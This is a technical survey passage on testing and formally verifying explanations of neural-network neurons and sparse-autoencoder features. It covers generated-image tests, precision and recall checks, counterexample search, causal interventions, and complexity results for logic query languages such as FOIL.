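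### Tests on generated images

New images for a free-text explanation are hard to collect by hand. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate them instead:

1. Give the explanation to a text-to-image model and generate a set of images.
2. Record the neuron's activations on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The comparison uses two scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other score is the difference in mean activation between the generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

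To check the method, Kopf and colleagues applied it to output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in four networks, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated images activated the neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class.

They then compared three methods on 50 neurons near the output of each of six networks. MILAN generates free-form descriptions, CLIP-Dissect selects from a list of words, and INVERT selects from the labels of a dataset. The table shows the average AUC.

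| Network | Training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest AUC in four of the six networks, but it also selects its labels by AUC, which gives it an advantage. CLIP-Dissect has the highest mean activation difference in five of the six. MILAN is close to chance. Some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to turn into images, so its low scores may partly reflect the limits of the image generator. A fourth method, FALCON, was also close to chance when Kopf and colleagues tested it on several layers of ResNet18. All four methods did worse in lower layers.

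The ranking provides little evidence about logical languages. INVERT can combine labels with logical operators, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to one label per neuron. Neither of their scores is among the five that passed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, and CoSy is especially weak at detecting explanations that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on all pets, generated pictures of dogs will activate it strongly, so "dog" will score about as well as "pet".

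### Strict tests of free-text explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of a language model's neurons for both kinds of error. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

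For each explanation, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that matched it and put each into a sentence. If the neuron did not fire on a phrase, the explanation was too broad. A large body of text was also searched for phrases that activated the neuron, to check whether the explanation covered them.

Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 explanations, a higher GPT-4 score did not mean a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

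The original scores missed such errors because they were based on only ten texts per neuron: five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts contains it. Huang and colleagues would find the error because they would test "2001" directly.

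Many of the explanations were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a language with exact rules, such as a programming language, might be a better medium. People would also need training to read a restricted form of English, so it would lose much of its advantage over a formal language.

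### Looking for counterexamples

Random texts rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so even a very broad explanation can separate the two groups. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead select negative sentences similar to the positive ones, which exposes explanations that are too broad. They also replace a single free-text description with a structured one of several components, since a feature may respond to more than one thing.

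An agent (a language model that carries out a task in several steps) can run such tests itself. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps several competing explanations of a feature. For each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, measures the activations, and revises the explanation where it failed. These revisions make the final explanation more precise, but the texts that guided them can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

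Ma and colleagues used counterexamples to test whether features represent reasoning. After inserting individual tokens into ordinary text, they still had features that this did not activate, and they examined 248 of them. For each, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, which counted if they reached half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning texts
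- paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not activate it, which counted if they stayed below 5% of that maximum

The model had up to ten rounds and stopped early after finding three of each. It classified none of the 248 features as reasoning features and classified 236, with high confidence, as responding to something else. Many fired on phrases such as "Let's break down" whether or not reasoning followed.

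A few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that a feature fires on all reasoning and nothing else. They do not measure how often the claim is wrong, because the model searched specifically for failures. The result also depends on what Gemini classifies as reasoning.

### Why formulas are easier to refute

A formula with fixed semantics leaves less room for such disputes. "(Table OR chair) AND dining room" uses three labels, which gives eight combinations to test. The feature should fire for the three that include "dining room" and at least one of the other labels, and for none of the other five. If the feature fires on a dining room with neither a table nor a chair, the formula is wrong in that case, because OR has a fixed meaning that can't be reinterpreted to fit.

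The same method can find inputs that distinguish two explanations. Going through the eight combinations shows that the two tied formulas about ball pits, flowers and dining rooms disagree exactly when an image has both a ball pit and a dining room, so a researcher should make such an image. In description logics, a failed subsumption test can supply a scene in which two explanations disagree.

However, only the constructors have exact meanings, so people may still disagree about whether a bar stool is a chair. Most formulas for real neurons also have such a low IoU that counterexamples are common, and we learn little from one more. For these formulas, researchers need error rates on representative inputs. Counterexamples are most useful when someone claims that an explanation is exact, or when two explanations have similar scores.

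### Causal tests

An explanation can perfectly predict when a feature fires even if the network does not use the feature. Huang and colleagues tested for such use by swapping activations between inputs. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, then replacing that neuron's activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

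Huang and colleagues made such exchanges for groups of neurons in tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. Exchanging neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the answers about as often as exchanging randomly chosen ones, except in the number tasks, where it changed them somewhat more often. Exchanging neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words changed the answers much more often. In no task was changing one neuron enough. The information may be spread over many neurons, so this result does not mean that every explanation was wrong about what activates its neuron.

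Liu and Deng found clearer effects for sparse-autoencoder features. They selected features whose weights favour a group of related output tokens, such as different forms of "trust". They set each feature to zero on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in its main token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability). In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than for a comparable feature without such a group. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparable features. The effects may be smaller on ordinary text, where activations are lower.

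Testing thousands of features this way will produce some false positives. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a statistical test that limits the expected share of false positives among the features it accepts. Researchers can look at the results as they arrive and stop at any time without weakening this guarantee.

### What can be proved

No number of tests can establish that an explanation holds for every possible input. A proof could, but a program can only prove statements about properties with exact definitions, such as "the text contains 'If' before 'then'" or "the average brightness of these four pixels is at least 0.8". It cannot prove that a feature fires on every picture of a dog, because nobody has a formal definition of "dog" in terms of pixels.

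Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study conditions of the form

$$\varphi ::= \varphi \land \varphi \mid t \leq b, \qquad t ::= c \cdot x \mid t + t,$$

where $x$ is an input or output of the network and $b$ and $c$ are fixed rational numbers. Each condition is an AND of linear inequalities. The reachability problem is to decide whether some input satisfies one condition while the network's output satisfies another.

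To prove that a feature fires whenever $\varphi$ holds, we check whether any input satisfies $\varphi$ but gives an activation at or below the threshold. If none does, the explanation has perfect precision on all inputs. To prove perfect recall, we must show that the feature never fires when $\varphi$ is false, which means checking the reverse of each inequality in $\varphi$.

Sälzer and Lange consider networks of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are positive, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time. Reachability is therefore in NP, because the list of positive units is a short proof. Earlier researchers had proposed the input as the proof but had not shown that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Trying every list is slow, since 30 units have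 more than a billion combinations.

The problem is NP-hard because ReLU networks can evaluate Boolean formulas. For values of 0 and 1, the clause "p OR NOT q" becomes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(q - p),$$

which is 0 if p is 0 and q is 1, and 1 otherwise. Adding the results for all clauses gives the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is true. Two more ReLU units per variable can compute its distance from 1/2, and requiring this distance to be 1/2 forces a variable between 0 and 1 to take one of those two values.

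The problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A second-layer feature is the output of such a network, so this result applies to single features. First-layer features are easier, since each depends on a single weighted sum. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification also remains NP-complete for deep networks with only four units per layer.

Real networks can be harder to verify than these idealised ones. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verification is PSPACE-hard for networks that store numbers with few digits, if the conditions refer to individual bits. It is undecidable for some networks that process graphs.

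### Explanation queries for different models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams and ReLU networks, all with binary inputs and a yes-or-no output. A perceptron outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is similar to a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin, and no path tests the same input twice.

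Several of their questions concern sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input values that guarantees that decision, whatever the other inputs are. If the decision is that a feature fires, a sufficient reason is an AND of input values with perfect precision.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
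| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ values? | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

$\Sigma_2^p$ is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time with calls to an NP solver. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems.

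Sufficient reasons are easy to check for a perceptron because we can set each free input to its worst value. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and −1 and the threshold is 2. If the first input is 1, the sum is lowest when the second is 0 and the third is 1, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. This meets the threshold, so the perceptron still outputs "yes" and the first input alone is a sufficient reason.

Counting corresponds to measuring precision over all possible inputs, with each equally likely. This is #P-complete even for a perceptron (a single neuron). Requiring an exact answer or a proof makes the problem hard, while an estimate takes much less computation. By a standard bound, about 18,500 random inputs that satisfy the explanation are enough to estimate its precision to within 0.01 with 95% probability.

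Most possible inputs are also unrealistic. For example, nearly all arrays of pixels look like noise, so an explanation could fail on some of them and still hold for every photograph. *Hard to Explain* (2024) restricts explanation queries to realistic inputs, which a second model identifies. If this second model is a ReLU network, queries about a simple decision diagram or perceptron can become as hard as queries about such a network.

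### FOIL

Each question in the table needs its own algorithm. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, propose a language called FOIL in which users can write such questions themselves. Its variables stand for partial instances, which are lists of values that can be 0, 1 or unknown (⊥). FOIL is first-order logic with two basic predicates:

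- $\text{Pos}(x)$ is true if $x$ has no unknown values and the model's output for it is "yes".
- $x \subseteq y$ is true if $y$ agrees with every known value in $x$.

For example, suppose a bank's model decides on loans using seven facts about a person: a stable job, age over 40, a previous loan, owning a house, having children, being married and a criminal record. The question "Would the model give a loan to any married person without children?" becomes

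$$\exists x\,\big(\text{Pos}(x) \land (\bot, \bot, \bot, \bot, 0, 1, \bot) \subseteq x\big).$$

We can also define $\text{Full}(x)$, which is true if $x$ has no unknown values, and then

$$\text{AllPos}(x) = \forall y\,\big((x \subseteq y \land \text{Full}(y)) \rightarrow \text{Pos}(y)\big).$$

AllPos is true if every way of filling in the unknown values gives a "yes". AllNeg is the corresponding predicate for "no".

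With 100 inputs there are $2^{100}$ full instances, so a program cannot answer queries by trying them all. Arenas and colleagues treat the query as fixed and measure how the running time grows with the model. They found polynomial-time methods in several cases:

- On decision trees, and on decision diagrams that test inputs in a fixed order, queries with only "there exists" or only "for all" take polynomial time. However, queries with only "there exists" cannot express that an instance has no unknown values.
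- On perceptrons, both kinds of query remain polynomial if they can also use Full, AllPos and AllNeg. With these additions, some become NP-hard on decision trees and ordered diagrams.
- Every FOIL query takes polynomial time on ordered diagrams that test every input on each path and have a limited number of nodes for each input.

Even a decision tree can therefore be hard to query. One NP-hard question is whether a partial instance can be completed so that the answer is "yes" and stays "yes" if any single input changes. In tests, the prototype answered each of 60 random queries within 2.5 seconds on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 inputs, but it supports only part of the language.

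### Languages that use SAT solvers

FOIL cannot express some common questions. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any value makes it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer values. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for "a OR (b AND c)", and all three are true. Then {a} and {b, c} are both minimal, but only {a} is minimum. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) proves that no FOIL formula defines minimum sufficient reasons, even for decision trees. It also shows that some FOIL queries on decision trees are probably too hard to answer with polynomially many calls to an NP solver.

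The new language therefore adds a predicate that compares how many values two partial instances leave unknown, and restricts how formulas can combine "there exists" and "for all". Queries in one version need only a constant number of calls to an NP solver. An optimisation version, OPT-DT-FOIL, can find the best explanation by a chosen criterion with polynomially many calls.

For an image of 784 pixels, about ten solver calls are enough to find the size of a minimum sufficient reason. A program can first use the solver to check whether a sufficient reason with at most 392 pixels exists, then halve the remaining range of sizes after each call. Each of these questions is in NP because sufficient reasons for a decision tree are easy to check.

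Arenas and colleagues implemented part of this approach with a SAT solver, which took seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of inputs. For one tree trained on handwritten digits, the solver found that changing a single pixel in an image of a 3 reversed the classification.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, extend the approach beyond decision trees. Their language, ExplAIner, has three layers. The lowest only compares partial instances, the middle one adds the quantifiers AllPos and AllNeg, and the top one combines the resulting statements with AND, OR and NOT. Evaluating a fixed query takes a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, while an optimisation version, Opt-FOIL, takes polynomially many.

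These guarantees apply to any kind of model for which a program can evaluate AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time. Decision trees and certain Boolean circuits meet this condition. For ReLU networks, AllPos is the same as checking a sufficient reason for a "yes", which is co-NP-complete, so the guarantees do not apply unless P equals NP.

### From whole models to single features

These languages query a model's final output, but they only require a yes-or-no function of binary inputs. We can obtain one for a feature by cutting off the network after it and applying the activation threshold. $\text{Pos}(x)$ then means that the feature fires on $x$. If an explanation is an AND of input values, we can write these values as a partial instance $e$. The explanation is exact if

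$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Full}(x) \rightarrow (\text{Pos}(x) \leftrightarrow e \subseteq x)\big).$$

For an explanation with OR, we replace $e \subseteq x$ with $e_1 \subseteq x \lor \ldots \lor e_k \subseteq x$. We can write any Boolean formula over the inputs this way, although it may become much longer. If we add the predicate that compares numbers of unknown values, we could also use FOIL to ask for the smallest change that stops the feature from firing.

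The efficient algorithms would apply to a first-layer feature with binary inputs, because such a feature is a perceptron. They would not apply directly to a deeper feature, which depends on many ReLU units. Researchers could approximate the deeper feature with a decision tree and query the tree, but any proof would then hold only for the tree.

Text inputs are exact, but there are many of them. If we write each token as 16 binary digits, a text of 1,000 tokens has 16,000 inputs. The condition "'if' occurs earlier" becomes an OR over all earlier positions. The attention weights in a transformer also involve exponentials, which the results for ReLU networks do not cover.

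For images, the inputs are pixel values, so none of these languages can refer to dogs or bicycles directly. One workaround is to define "dog" as whatever a particular classifier labels as a dog. If the classifier and the network up to the feature both consist of ReLU units, a verifier could in principle prove that the feature fires whenever the classifier detects a dog. The proof would inherit the classifier's mistakes, including any noise images it labels as dogs.
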